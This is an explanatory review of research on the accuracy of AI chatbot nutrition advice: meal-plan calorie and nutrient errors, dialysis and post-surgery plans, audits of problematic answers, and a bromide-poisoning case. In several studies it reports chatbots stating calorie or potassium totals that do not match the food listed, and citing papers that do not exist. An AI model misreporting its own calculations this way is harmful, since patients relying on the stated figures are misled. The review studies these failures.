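The government also changed how it reviewed the evidence. In *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, it criticises its scientific advisory committee for framing its analysis around health equity, and says it carried out a separate review to correct the deficiencies. By the campaign group CSPI's count, the government rejected more than half of the committee's recommendations. The disputed process is a reason to check the new figure carefully, but it doesn't mean the figure is wrong.

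The evidence supports 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day for overweight adults who are trying to lose weight. For other healthy adults, that range is acceptable but its benefits are unproven, and 0.8 grams remains a defensible minimum.

### What counts as a chatbot error?

Some plans are wrong by any authority's standard. If a chatbot gives the 70 kg adult 35 grams of protein a day, that is below every value in the table, and more than half of healthy people his size would need more. A long-term menu with 5 mg of iron a day would be enough for only about one in twenty menstruating women. A daily 60 mg iron supplement exceeds the US upper limit of 45 mg, so a chatbot should not recommend it to a healthy person without medical advice. If a chatbot tells the 22-year-old woman that 800 calories a day will maintain her weight, its estimate is about 1,000 calories below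 the bottom of her predicted range.

Errors of fact and arithmetic are also clear. A menu is mislabelled if the chatbot lists its total as 2,400 calories but the foods add up to 1,900. Giving the recommended allowance for protein as 1.2 grams per kilogram of body weight is also an error, even though 1.2 is a defensible target.

In other cases the chatbot's answer reflects one side of a real disagreement. A tester should not mark it down just for recommending 60 grams of protein rather than 100, or 16 mg of iron for a woman, unless the user asked for a particular country's values. A diet that gets 38 percent of its energy from fat is outside the acceptable range, but nobody can say with confidence that it is worse than one that gets 35 percent. The date of the test also matters, because a chatbot tested in 2025 could not have used guidelines published in January 2026.

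Calorie targets need a different test because the error for one person is so large. A target 300 calories below the equation's prediction could be right for a particular woman, but a chatbot that is 300 calories too low for every woman in a large test is making a systematic error. In the committee's own data, the equations' average error was less than one calorie for women and about 29 for men. Researchers should therefore report a chatbot's average error across many cases as well as its error in each case.

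A plan can meet every reference intake and still be dangerous for someone with a condition such as kidney disease. Testers can detect such errors only if their cases include a medical history.

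## Do chatbot meal plans meet the recommendations?

Chatbot meal plans usually contain sensible foods but often get the amounts wrong. In a May 2026 test of 315 daily menus, plans from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot typically fell 284 to 546 calories a day short of the target. Plans for patients had more serious faults. In one test, all four chatbots understated the potassium and phosphorus in plans for people on dialysis, who must limit both.

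A meal plan can have three different calorie figures: the target in the user's request, the total the chatbot gives, and the energy in the food itself. The total can match the target exactly even when the food contains hundreds of calories too few. To find the actual energy, researchers enter each food and its weight into dietary analysis software, which multiplies the weights by values from a food composition table and adds up the results.

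### Plans for healthy adults

Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, imitated a Polish user with no special knowledge of nutrition or chatbots. Dobrowolski used free accounts to ask ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Microsoft 365 Copilot (GPT-5) for 35-day meal plans for a healthy person aged 19 to 30. Dobrowolski set a calorie target and a food budget of 110 zloty a week, and told the chatbots to follow Polish guidelines and nutrient standards. If a plan left out days or food weights, Dobrowolski asked for the missing details but never for a healthier menu.

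The table shows the mean or median calories in a day's menu, depending on how the values were distributed. The number in brackets is how many days, out of 35, came within 10 percent of the target.

| Target | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,711 (9) | 1,540 (0) | 1,699 (10) |
| 2,500 | 2,152 (12) | 1,965 (2) | 2,216 (11) |
| 3,000 | 2,522 (8) | 2,629 (13) | 2,454 (6) |

Only 71 of the 315 menus came within 10 percent of the calorie target. Someone who needs 2,500 calories a day and follows ChatGPT's plan exactly would eat about 350 too few, and would slowly lose weight without meaning to. This error is about as large as the uncertainty in predicting one person's energy needs, but it doesn't average out over a month because most of the menus are off in the same direction.

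Dobrowolski suspects that the chatbots often left out cooking fat and spreads, and the arithmetic supports this. ChatGPT's 2,000-calorie menus were 289 calories short, roughly the energy in two and a half tablespoons of oil. Adding that much oil would raise fat from 23.5 to about 35 percent of energy, in the middle of the Polish range of 30 to 40 percent. The budget may also have kept portions small, so a user who doesn't mention money might get larger ones.

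In the plans as written, fat supplied an average of 22 to 28 percent of the energy, depending on the chatbot. That is too little by the Polish standard but acceptable by the US one, which starts at 20 percent. It counts as an error because the request named the Polish standards. Carbohydrate was within the Polish range for all three chatbots.

ChatGPT's and Copilot's menus mostly had enough vitamins and minerals, although Copilot's were low in iodine on more than half of the days. Gemini did worse, especially at 2,000 calories, where 63 percent of its menus had too little folate and 86 percent too little potassium. No menu reached the Polish value for vitamin D of 15 micrograms a day, and most had about 3. This shortfall is minor because people make most of their vitamin D in sunlight and Poland recommends supplements.

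These percentages count single days, which may be too strict a test because reference intakes apply to averages over time. But Dobrowolski used the average requirement where Poland has one, which is a lenient test. At 2,000 calories, a typical ChatGPT menu contained 13.9 mg of iron and a typical Gemini menu 9.6 mg. Both exceed the Polish average requirement for women, 8 mg, but fall short of the European Union's allowance of 16 mg for women who menstruate.

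The chatbots were better at choosing foods. In *Compliance of large language model generated meal plans with polish dietary recommendations* (2026), Dobrowolski scored the same 315 menus against nine official recommendations. Copilot followed a median of seven a day, ChatGPT six and Gemini five. Every menu kept red meat within the limit, and nearly all had enough fruit and vegetables. Copilot included oily fish twice a week in all 15 weeks of its plans, ChatGPT in four and Gemini in five. The chatbots did worst on whole grains. No ChatGPT menu had them at every meal, and the other two chatbots managed this on fewer than one day in ten.

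### Plans for weight loss

An older study also found good food choices but unreliable amounts. Kaya Kaçar, Kaçar and Avery (2025), in *Diet Quality and Caloric Accuracy in AI-Generated Diet Plans*, asked ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini and Copilot for one-day menus of 1,400 to 1,800 calories for a 35-year-old man or woman. They scored the 30 menus on the Diet Quality Index-International, a 100-point scale introduced in 2003 to compare diets across countries. The menus averaged 72, with almost full marks for variety and 34 out of 40 for supplying enough of selected foods and nutrients.

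The menus scored only 0.3 out of 10 for balance, which covers the proportions of protein, fat and carbohydrate and of different types of fat. This score makes the menus look worse than they are, because the index gives no points for the protein, fat and carbohydrate proportions if protein supplies more than 17 percent of energy, while the US range for protein goes up to 35 percent. Many menus written by dietitians would also score zero on that part.

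Seven of ChatGPT's ten menus came within 10 percent of the calorie target, compared with five of Copilot's and two of Gemini's. Half of Gemini's menus missed by 20 percent or more.

In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) examined whether chatbots cut too much from teenagers' diets. They invented profiles of a boy and a girl with overweight and a boy and a girl with obesity, all aged 15. They gave each profile's age, height and weight to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat (GPT-5) and Perplexity, and asked in Turkish for a three-day weight-loss plan. A dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote a one-day menu for each profile as the reference.

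The chatbots' plans contained 695 fewer calories a day on average than the dietitian's. The published results imply averages of roughly 1,530 calories for the chatbots and 2,230 for the dietitian. The chatbots' plans also had 115 grams less carbohydrate and 20 grams less protein, although protein made up a larger share of their calories.

Part of the gap comes from different goals. The dietitian followed guidance that teenagers with overweight should hold their weight steady as they grow, and cut 500 calories a day only for the two with obesity. The chatbots were asked for weight-loss plans in all four cases. If the dietitian had made the same cut for everyone, the average gap would have been about 445 calories, which is still large for a growing teenager. Deciding not to restrict a teenager's food, even when the teenager asks for it, is part of the expertise that the chatbots lacked.

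The plans in this study were also low in carbohydrate, which supplied 32 to 36 percent of energy. Bilen and colleagues suggest that the chatbots reproduce the low-carbohydrate weight-loss diets common online. Dobrowolski's results fit this, because the plans for healthy adults who were not trying to lose weight got 54 to 59 percent of their energy from carbohydrate. The wording of a request may therefore change the type of diet as well as the number of calories.

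### Plans for people with a medical condition

In *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026) asked six versions of three chatbots for three-day meal plans for type 2 diabetes, with a target of 1,800 calories a day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1,973 calories, which was over the target. The others fell short: the three versions of ChatGPT-5 averaged 1,567 to 1,617, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,466 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,413. ChatGPT-5 Thinking, which works through more intermediate steps before answering, was no closer to the target than the faster ChatGPT-5 Instant. The researchers also asked for vitamin and mineral values, but none of the chatbots gave calculated amounts for each day.

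A calorie shortfall may do little harm to an adult with diabetes who wants to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone whose insulin dose assumes a certain amount of carbohydrate. In kidney failure, errors in single minerals matter more than calorie errors. Patients usually have haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, three times a week, and the potassium that builds up between sessions can disturb the heart's rhythm. Excess phosphorus damages bones and blood vessels.

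Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026) created 50 fictional patients from US national statistics for *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*. Each request included the patient's weight, test results, budget, food preferences and daily nutrient limits, along with an instruction to look up the values. Between February and April 2025, the team tested o3-mini in ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking Experimental and Llama 3.1, with web search on where available. They then compared the nutrient amounts the chatbots stated with US, British and Australian food databases.

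All four chatbots understated potassium and phosphorus on average. ChatGPT's potassium figure was within 10 percent of the database value in 40 percent of plans, compared with 20 percent for Llama, 10 percent for Claude and 8 percent for Gemini. The stated potassium totals were nearly always within the patient's limit, except for Llama, where 76 percent were, so a patient who checked them against the dietitian's limits would usually have seen nothing wrong.

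Stated calories can mislead in the same way. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026) used the records of six real women with polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, a proposed new name for polycystic ovary syndrome. In March 2026 they used ChatGPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 2.0 to generate 216 daily menus, and asked each chatbot to state the nutrients.

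Gemini overstated the energy in its menus by an average of 531 calories a day. In the first plan for each of the six women, it stated at least 1,400 calories, but the menu contained fewer than 1,200, a level that normally calls for professional supervision. The other chatbots' average errors were smaller. Some overstated the energy and others understated it, including Claude, which was too low by an average of 184 calories.

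A diet plan for someone recovering from stomach surgery can fail because of what it leaves out. For *Guideline Compliance of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Diet Plans After Bariatric Surgery*, Bolat Yilmaz, Kenger and colleagues (2025) requested menus for 40 fictional patients at 5, 16 and 35 days after a sleeve gastrectomy, an operation that removes most of the stomach. Patients can eat very little at first, so guidelines recommend at least 60 grams of protein a day and supplements that include thiamine (vitamin B1). Severe thiamine deficiency can damage the brain and nerves.

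The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Grok-3 in March 2025. ChatGPT's menus typically had enough protein at every stage, while Grok's never did. But ChatGPT recommended a multivitamin in only 15 to 28 percent of its plans, depending on the stage, whereas Grok did so in at least 90 percent for days 5 and 35. Neither ChatGPT nor Grok mentioned thiamine in any plan for day 5. The requests were short and did not ask about supplements, but patients who don't know about thiamine wouldn't ask about it.

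### Judging a dish from a photograph

People also photograph a meal and ask whether they can eat it, so the chatbot must estimate the food's weight as well as its composition. *OmniFood-Bench* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on food photographs, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. These three models' weight estimates for home-cooked and restaurant food were wrong by 47 to 75 percent on average. For raw fruit and vegetables, the average error was above 140 percent, perhaps because a cherry tomato in close-up looks much like a full-sized tomato.

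Hidden ingredients cause errors too. GPT-5.1 recognised a plate of sweet and sour pork but estimated its carbohydrate at about 30 grams. The sugary glaze brought the true amount to more than 80 grams. The model then advised a user with diabetes to eat a moderate amount instead of avoiding the dish.

The researchers also asked the models to label each dish "normal intake," "controlled intake" or "avoid." Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. For kidney disease, GPT-5.1 was right for 41 percent of dishes, Gemini 3 Flash for 39 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 for 37 percent. For diabetes, the figures were 41, 27 and 29 percent.

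These scores are poor, but the answer key is also weak. Jiang and colleagues set the correct category from each dish's protein, fat and carbohydrate, and ignored potassium, phosphorus and sodium. A model that warned a dialysis patient about the potassium in a baked potato could lose a mark for good advice. The errors in weight are more convincing evidence than the kidney advice scores.

### Why the numbers go wrong

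A planner aiming for exactly 1,800 calories has to choose foods and set a weight for each, calculate their calories from a food table, add them up and adjust the portions. A chatbot without a food table or calculator predicts the figures instead. If the user asks for 1,800 calories, it is likely to write "Total: 1,800" whatever the listed foods add up to. Shi and colleagues also attribute the missed targets to this way of generating text, and suggest leaving the arithmetic to conventional software.

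Vague portions add to the problem. Between 20 and 70 percent of the dialysis plans, depending on the chatbot, included a mixed dish such as "Chinese bun" without listing its ingredients. Even a weight in grams can be ambiguous. For example, 100 grams of rice has about 360 calories if weighed dry and 130 if weighed after boiling. The analyst has to guess which the chatbot meant, so the "actual" figures in these studies also contain some error.

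Chatbots also choose each token partly by chance, so the same request can produce different plans. Bolat Yilmaz and colleagues repeated some of their requests. For one patient on a liquid diet, Grok generated two menus on the same day that contained 822 and 1,321 calories, and one from nine months earlier had 214. Variety is welcome if the nutrients stay similar, but this patient's energy intake would depend on which menu Grok happened to generate.

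Çalık and colleagues generated every plan three times and measured how well the repeats agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. ChatGPT scored 0.76 for energy, and the other three chatbots scored below 0.5. The scale compares the variation between repeats with the variation between patients, so a low score can also mean that a chatbot's plans for all six women contained similar amounts of energy. With only six women, the estimates are very imprecise.

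### How calorie estimates change with the weight of food

In *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026) isolated one step of the calculation by giving seven models the names and exact weights of 168 foods and asking for the calories. The weights ranged from a quarter of a usual portion to four times as much. The models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers did not test commercial chatbots.

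Twice as much of a food has twice the calories. The researchers measured how closely each model's estimates followed this rule with an exponent, β:

estimated calories = constant × weight^β

Doubling the weight doubles the estimate if the exponent β is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.62 if β is 0.7. Three of the models had exponents between 0.95 and 0.98, and the other four had exponents between 0.55 and 0.71. Those four were nearly right for a usual portion, but overestimated a quarter portion by 47 to 130 percent and underestimated a quadruple portion by 20 to 34 percent.

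For example, suppose a usual portion of boiled rice is 150 grams, or 195 calories. A model with an exponent of 0.7 that is correct at this weight would estimate 600 grams at about 515 calories instead of 780, and 38 grams at about 74 calories instead of 49. An athlete who logs large portions would eat more calories than the diary shows, and a dieter who logs small ones would eat fewer.

When the researchers asked the four weaker models for the calories per 100 grams, the typical error was only 11 to 21 percent, so lack of information was not the cause. The models' probabilities for each possible answer showed that they mostly settled on a single number between the calories of a remembered serving and the correctly calculated figure. Asking again and averaging the answers would therefore not remove the error.

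This finding explains only some of the faults in meal plans. If a model overestimates small portions, a low-calorie menu will contain less energy than stated, as Gemini's did in the study by Çalık and colleagues. Underestimating large portions should make a 3,000-calorie menu too big, but Dobrowolski found that those menus were too small. Omitted fat and addition errors are more likely causes of that shortfall.

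### Do calculators and food databases help?

Riccio and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, which was to ask each model for the calories per 100 grams and have a short computer program multiply the answer by the weight. For the smallest and largest portions, the four weaker models' estimates had typically been wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4. Using the program reduced this to a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Asking these models to reason step by step also helped, though less. One of the researchers owns a company that runs a food-logging app, but the team set its methods and success criteria before collecting the main results.

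The program can't correct a wrong value for the food itself, so the next step is to check it against an outside source. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, tried this on 30 ingredients. They first asked a model the same question repeatedly and took the median answer, but the typical error in nutrient values was still 31.9 percent. Adding consistency checks and fetching data from the web when needed reduced it to 10.1 percent.

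Language models are still useful for interpreting recipes, even if other software should do the sums. *CGU-ILALab at FoodBench-QA 2026* (2026) compares several ways of estimating nutrients from recipe text, and language models were more accurate than word matching or a smaller neural network. *Nutri-ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with other software. The model handles the conversation, looks up foods in a nutrient table and checks the user's dietary restrictions.

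Chatbots can get nutrient values wrong even when they can search the web. In the dialysis study, the chatbots were told to look up the values and had search where it was available, but most of their potassium figures were wrong. Some of the information is also hard to find. US food labels don't have to list phosphorus, and Shi and colleagues note that the US government's database lacks many foods from other cuisines. In their study, chatbots made about twice as many errors per plan, such as unclear dishes and missing instructions, when the patient asked for a particular cuisine.

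### How fair are the comparisons?

A single dietitian's menu is a weak standard, because another dietitian might write a quite different one. Karakas and colleagues concluded that most of the diabetes plans had too little fibre because they contained 25 to 32 grams a day, compared with 41 in the dietitian's menu. But the guideline they cite recommends at least 14 grams per 1,000 calories, and every chatbot's average met that. The dietitian in the study of teenagers also missed a target, writing menus with 36 to 37 percent of energy from fat when the limit was 35 percent.

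The evidence is less varied than the number of papers suggests. The studies of teenagers, diabetes and ovarian syndrome come from overlapping teams at Istanbul Atlas University, which used the same nutrition software and wrote their requests in Turkish. Dobrowolski's two papers analyse the same set of menus. The dialysis study, which used requests in English and three national databases, is a useful independent check. It also found large errors in the stated nutrient values.

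Most of the researchers sent one request and accepted the first answer. This makes the chatbots easier to compare, but a real user could reply that lunch is too small or ask the chatbot to add up the calories again. Such replies would probably fix some plans, though many users wouldn't know that anything needed fixing, since the stated total often looks right.

Using a single request also limits what these studies can show about personal advice. Karakas and colleagues criticise the chatbots for not asking about age, weight or other illnesses, but they requested a plan for "individuals with type 2 diabetes" and allowed no further messages. The chatbots did produce generic plans without an assessment, but if they had asked questions, they could not have used the answers.

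Dobrowolski also asked for 35 days of menus at once, which few people need, and ChatGPT and Gemini at first left out some of the days. Dobrowolski notes that an earlier study of one-day plans found energy values close to the target. Asking for a few days at a time may give better results, although the three-day diabetes plans also missed their target.

### What the newest tested models do

GPT-5.5, which Dobrowolski tested in May 2026, is the newest chatbot model in these studies of complete meal plans. Its menus were 289 to 478 calories short, and their energy content did not differ significantly from that of menus by Copilot, which used the older GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly in three of the 2026 studies, but Google had already released Gemini 3 Flash, which Jiang and colleagues tested only on photographs. These poor results should not count against Google's later models until someone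 repeats the tests on them.

Newer models show signs of improvement in the arithmetic. In the study by Riccio and colleagues, the three newest models, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, were the only ones whose calorie estimates rose almost in proportion to the weight of the food. In that test, the models received detailed instructions for a food-logging app. When the researchers simply asked how many calories were in a given weight of food, Qwen3.5's exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.70, where 1 means that estimates rise in exact proportion to weight. Only gpt-oss, which reasons before it answers, scaled its estimates accurately with both kinds of request.

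## How often are chatbots' answers to nutrition questions wrong?

Nobody has measured how often chatbots answer everyday nutrition questions wrongly, and published tests have produced widely different results. In February 2025, researchers asked chatbots questions worded to draw out misinformation, and experts judged 72 percent of the nutrition answers problematic. In September 2024, ChatGPT-4o answered questions from dietitians' public websites, and dietitians rated 96 percent of its answers good or very good. The best recent estimate comes from May 2026, when raters judged 16 percent of answers about vegetarian and vegan diets potentially harmful.

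### Questions that invite misinformation

The 72 percent figure comes from a test by Nick Tiller, the misinformation researcher at the Lundquist Institute, and six co-authors. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, the team asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each. Ten questions were about nutrition, ten were about athletic performance, and the rest were about cancer, vaccines and stem cells.

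The team worded its questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. One question asked how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). Raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria and has no proven advantage over pasteurised milk, so a good answer has to reject the question's assumption before discussing amounts.

Two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they counted an answer as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up using an ineffective treatment or being harmed. They also looked for false balance, the presentation of scientific and unscientific claims as equals. An answer could therefore be problematic without containing a false statement.

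The experts rated 30 percent of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic, or 49.6 percent in total. The highly problematic answers were about one in five of all answers and two in five of the problematic ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer mistakenly reported that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous. Nutrition was the worst subject, and Tiller told the New York Times that 72 percent of the 50 nutrition answers would be ineffective or harmful if followed.

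CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* lists a score for each subject, where a positive number means more problematic answers than expected. Nutrition scored highest, at +4.35, followed by athletic performance at +3.74, stem cells at +1.25, cancer at −2.12 and vaccines at −2.57.

About two-thirds of the answers on athletic performance were probably problematic. Eickhoff (2026) reports in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* that roughly a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. Subtracting those and the 36 problematic answers on nutrition from the total of 124 leaves about 63 among the 100 answers on stem cells and athletic performance, and the latter was the worse of the two.

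Accounts of the audit differ on how many of Grok's answers were highly problematic. BMJ Group's press release gives 29 of 50 (58 percent), but that figure must include the somewhat problematic answers. Eickhoff gives comparable figures of 52 percent for ChatGPT and 50 percent for Meta AI. If all three figures counted only highly problematic answers, these chatbots would account for 80, but the experts found only 49 across all five chatbots. The statistics in the paper's abstract imply that Grok had about 15, compared with about ten for each chatbot if all had been equally good. Overall answer quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

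The form of the question mattered more than the choice of chatbot. Half the questions were closed, usually with one correct answer, and half were open, typically asking for a list. The experts rated 40 of the 125 answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 9 of the 125 answers to closed ones. An open question such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" prompts the chatbot to list supplements, even though many healthy people need none.

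BMJ Group says the chatbots gave few caveats or disclaimers, but Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, reports that most answers included a caveat or a suggestion to consult a professional, from 28 of 50 for ChatGPT to 44 of 50 for Gemini. Both descriptions could be accurate if the chatbots stated doubtful claims confidently and then added a routine line about seeing a doctor, without identifying which part of the answer was doubtful.

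For the closed questions, the researchers also asked the chatbots for ten scientific references. No chatbot produced a completely accurate list, and some of the papers they cited did not exist. Chatbots that search the web can now link to real pages, so this result may be more out of date than the others.

Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of their questions may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Their co-author Asker Jeukendrup, a sports nutrition scientist, defends the method in *When AI gets health questions wrong*, arguing that real questions are also shaped by fear, headlines and social media. People do ask loaded questions, but the audit can't show how often. The nutrition result also rests on only ten questions, so a different ten could have produced a very different percentage.

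### ChatGPT's answers compared with dietitians' answers

The most favourable result comes from Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson, in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, published in the journal mHealth in February 2026. They collected 247 questions from eight websites where dietitians answer the public, on subjects such as weight management, diabetes and digestion, and picked 100 at random. Between September 10 and 20, 2024, they entered each question into ChatGPT-4o in a new conversation.

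Eight US dietitians then rated the answers without knowing their source. ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.56 for the dietitians' answers. For empathy, ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.62 and the dietitians' 3.21. Only 3 percent of the dietitians' answers reached 4 for quality, the level the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the two sets of answers had similar word counts and the longer dietitian answers did no better.

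The dietitians' answers were easier to read on one standard measure, mainly because they used shorter words. On another, both sets of answers required about a tenth-grade reading level, above the sixth- to eighth-grade level that US health agencies recommend for public information.

The study's biggest weakness is that four of the raters saw only ChatGPT's answers and the other four saw only the dietitians'. If the second group was stricter, ChatGPT would look better than it was. The statistical tests can't rule this out, because they treat the answers as the sample and there were only four raters on each side. Strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the gap's true size is unknown. Having each rater score some answers from both sets would have avoided this problem.

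The quality score also combined clinical accuracy with clarity, readability and usefulness. Ayres and colleagues did not ask the raters to list factual errors, so a polished answer with one dangerous omission could still score well. The dietitians had written short, informal replies for a website and did not expect anyone to grade them. Their answers were public, so ChatGPT's training text may have included some of them.

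| | BMJ Open audit | Ayres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Free versions of five chatbots, February 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, September 2024 |
| Nutrition questions | 10, worded to draw out misinformation | 100, from dietitians' websites |
| Raters | Two experts per subject | Eight dietitians, in two separate groups |
| Main judgment | Could following the answer lead to harm or ineffective treatment? | Is the answer accurate, clear and useful? |
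| Comparison with people | None | Dietitians' website answers |
| Result | 72 percent of nutrition answers problematic | 96 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good |

The second result is much better even though it comes from the older test, so improvements in the models can't explain the difference. The main reason is probably the choice of questions. A dietitian's website attracts common questions with well-established answers, whereas Tiller and colleagues looked for subjects on which there is a lot of bad advice online.

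### Ordinary questions about vegetarian and vegan diets

A more recent study, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), avoids several of these problems. The researchers gathered 192 questions from search trends, health forums and vegetarian websites, and kept 58. Ten members of the public checked that the wording sounded natural. Between May 20 and 27, 2026, the researchers asked five chatbots each question once: ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Thinking), Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot in its Think Deeper mode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao (Seed-Doubao V3.7.2).

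The team first wrote down what a safe and accurate reply to each question should contain, based on guidelines and research reviews. Five raters with clinical nutrition training then judged all 290 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They agreed closely on which answers were unsafe.

The raters classed 47 answers (16 percent) as potentially harmful. DeepSeek gave six of these, ChatGPT seven, Copilot eight, Gemini 12 and Doubao 14. The differences between individual chatbots were not statistically significant.

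All 47 potentially harmful answers were to 14 of the 58 questions. Two-thirds of the answers to those 14 questions were potentially harmful, including all of Doubao's. A researcher could therefore get a much higher or lower overall rate by changing the mix of questions, even with the same models and raters.

The 14 questions covered vitamin B12, iodine from seaweed, selenium from Brazil nuts, pregnancy, feeding infants, kidney and thyroid disease, and symptoms such as persistent fatigue. Many of the flagged answers were mostly correct but dangerously vague. For example, a chatbot might recommend a B12 supplement to a vegan and then add that some seaweeds contain the vitamin. Seaweed is not a reliable source, and someone who ate it instead of taking the supplement could slowly become deficient.

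A long B12 deficiency can permanently damage nerves, so if a vegan asks about numb or tingling feet, a chatbot should tell them to see a doctor soon as well as listing B12-rich foods. Brazil nuts are a good source of selenium, but the amount varies widely from nut to nut, and a handful every day can exceed the upper limit.

Zhou and colleagues scored accuracy separately from safety. The median accuracy was 4 out of 5 for ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek, 3.2 for Gemini and 3 for Doubao. ChatGPT also had the highest score for empathy, but 12 percent of its answers were potentially harmful. A reassuring tone can do harm if it makes a warning sign seem less urgent.

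The definition of a potentially harmful answer was broad, like that of "problematic" in the BMJ Open audit, and included leaving out an important warning. The much lower rate could reflect better models, more neutral questions or both. Tiller told the New York Times that chatbots probably give more appropriate answers now than they did in his test, though he doubts that all the problems have gone. Asking current models his original questions would show how much they have improved.

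The 16 percent figure may be too low for some users. Zhou and colleagues excluded highly individual questions about diagnosis and treatment, and they switched on the slower reasoning modes where the chatbots offered them. They also asked questions only in English and allowed no follow-up messages. The study didn't compare the chatbots with dietitians, doctors or vegan websites, so it can't show whether any of these would have given fewer harmful answers.

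### Knowing the facts and advising a person

Chatbots are generally good at explaining established facts. In *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?*, published by the British Dietetic Association in December 2025, the dietitian Nichola Ludlam-Raine reviewed answers from ChatGPT and Google to five popular nutrition questions. Ludlam-Raine found that AI explains the basics clearly and often gets broad principles right. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because it rests on one reviewer and five questions.

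Earlier language models did well in dietetic exams. Ayres and colleagues describe a study by Sun and colleagues in which an AI dietitian for type 2 diabetes performed about as well as licensed dietitians on China's registered dietitian exam. Its recommendations mostly followed professional guidelines, but they left out foods from patients' own cultures and varied in detail. Zhou and colleagues cite other research in which models' results on dietitian exam questions depended on the subject, the difficulty and how the researchers phrased the request.

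Exam questions include the facts needed to answer them, but clients often leave out the most important fact, as Alex Rawdin did with his kidney stones, and a dietitian has to ask for it. A model can therefore pass the exam and still give bad advice to someone who hasn't mentioned an illness.

In research on medical diagnosis, AI models did much worse when patient information was missing. In a 2025 test that Eickhoff describes, 21 models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80 percent of the time when they had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. With examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90 percent. Marc Succi, a co-author of the study, told the Washington Post (in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that the models did badly when they had to reason from limited, uncertain data.

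Tests in which researchers type in a complete question may overestimate how well ordinary users will do. Eickhoff also describes a February 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which chatbots working alone reached the right medical answer almost 95 percent of the time. People who used the same chatbots got it right less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who didn't use a chatbot. The study was about medical problems, and the gap may be smaller for a simple question such as which beans have the most protein.

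Matching the guidelines for a particular disease is harder for chatbots than getting general facts right. Ayres and colleagues describe research by Naja and colleagues on ChatGPT's advice for diabetes and metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure and excess fat around the waist. Raters often found the answers clear and well organised. Yet the answers frequently left out essential advice from the guidelines, such as how far to cut calories, how to divide them between nutrients and how much to exercise, and a patient would have no way of noticing the omissions.

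Full treatment plans are harder still. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* tested four chatbots on planning intravenous feeding for ten simulated patients in critical condition. ChatGPT wrote a complete plan for all ten, Gemini for six and Perplexity for four. Their median accuracy was 58, 44 and 39 percent, respectively. Copilot did not produce a plan for any patient. Few members of the public would ask for such a plan, so these scores are weak evidence of how chatbots handle everyday questions, but they show how far accuracy can fall when an answer has to combine many details about one patient. The tests with dietary analysis software found that chatbots' calculations of the nutritional content of ordinary meal plans are also unreliable.

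### When people followed the advice

In the best-known case of harm, a 60-year-old man developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, after replacing table salt with sodium bromide. Doctors from the University of Washington described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The man was worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months.

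A man who had sought diet advice from ChatGPT arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He claimed that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he tried to escape from the hospital. Bromide was once a common sedative, and in the early twentieth century bromism, or bromide poisoning, was linked to nearly 10 percent of psychiatric admissions, but the condition is now rare.

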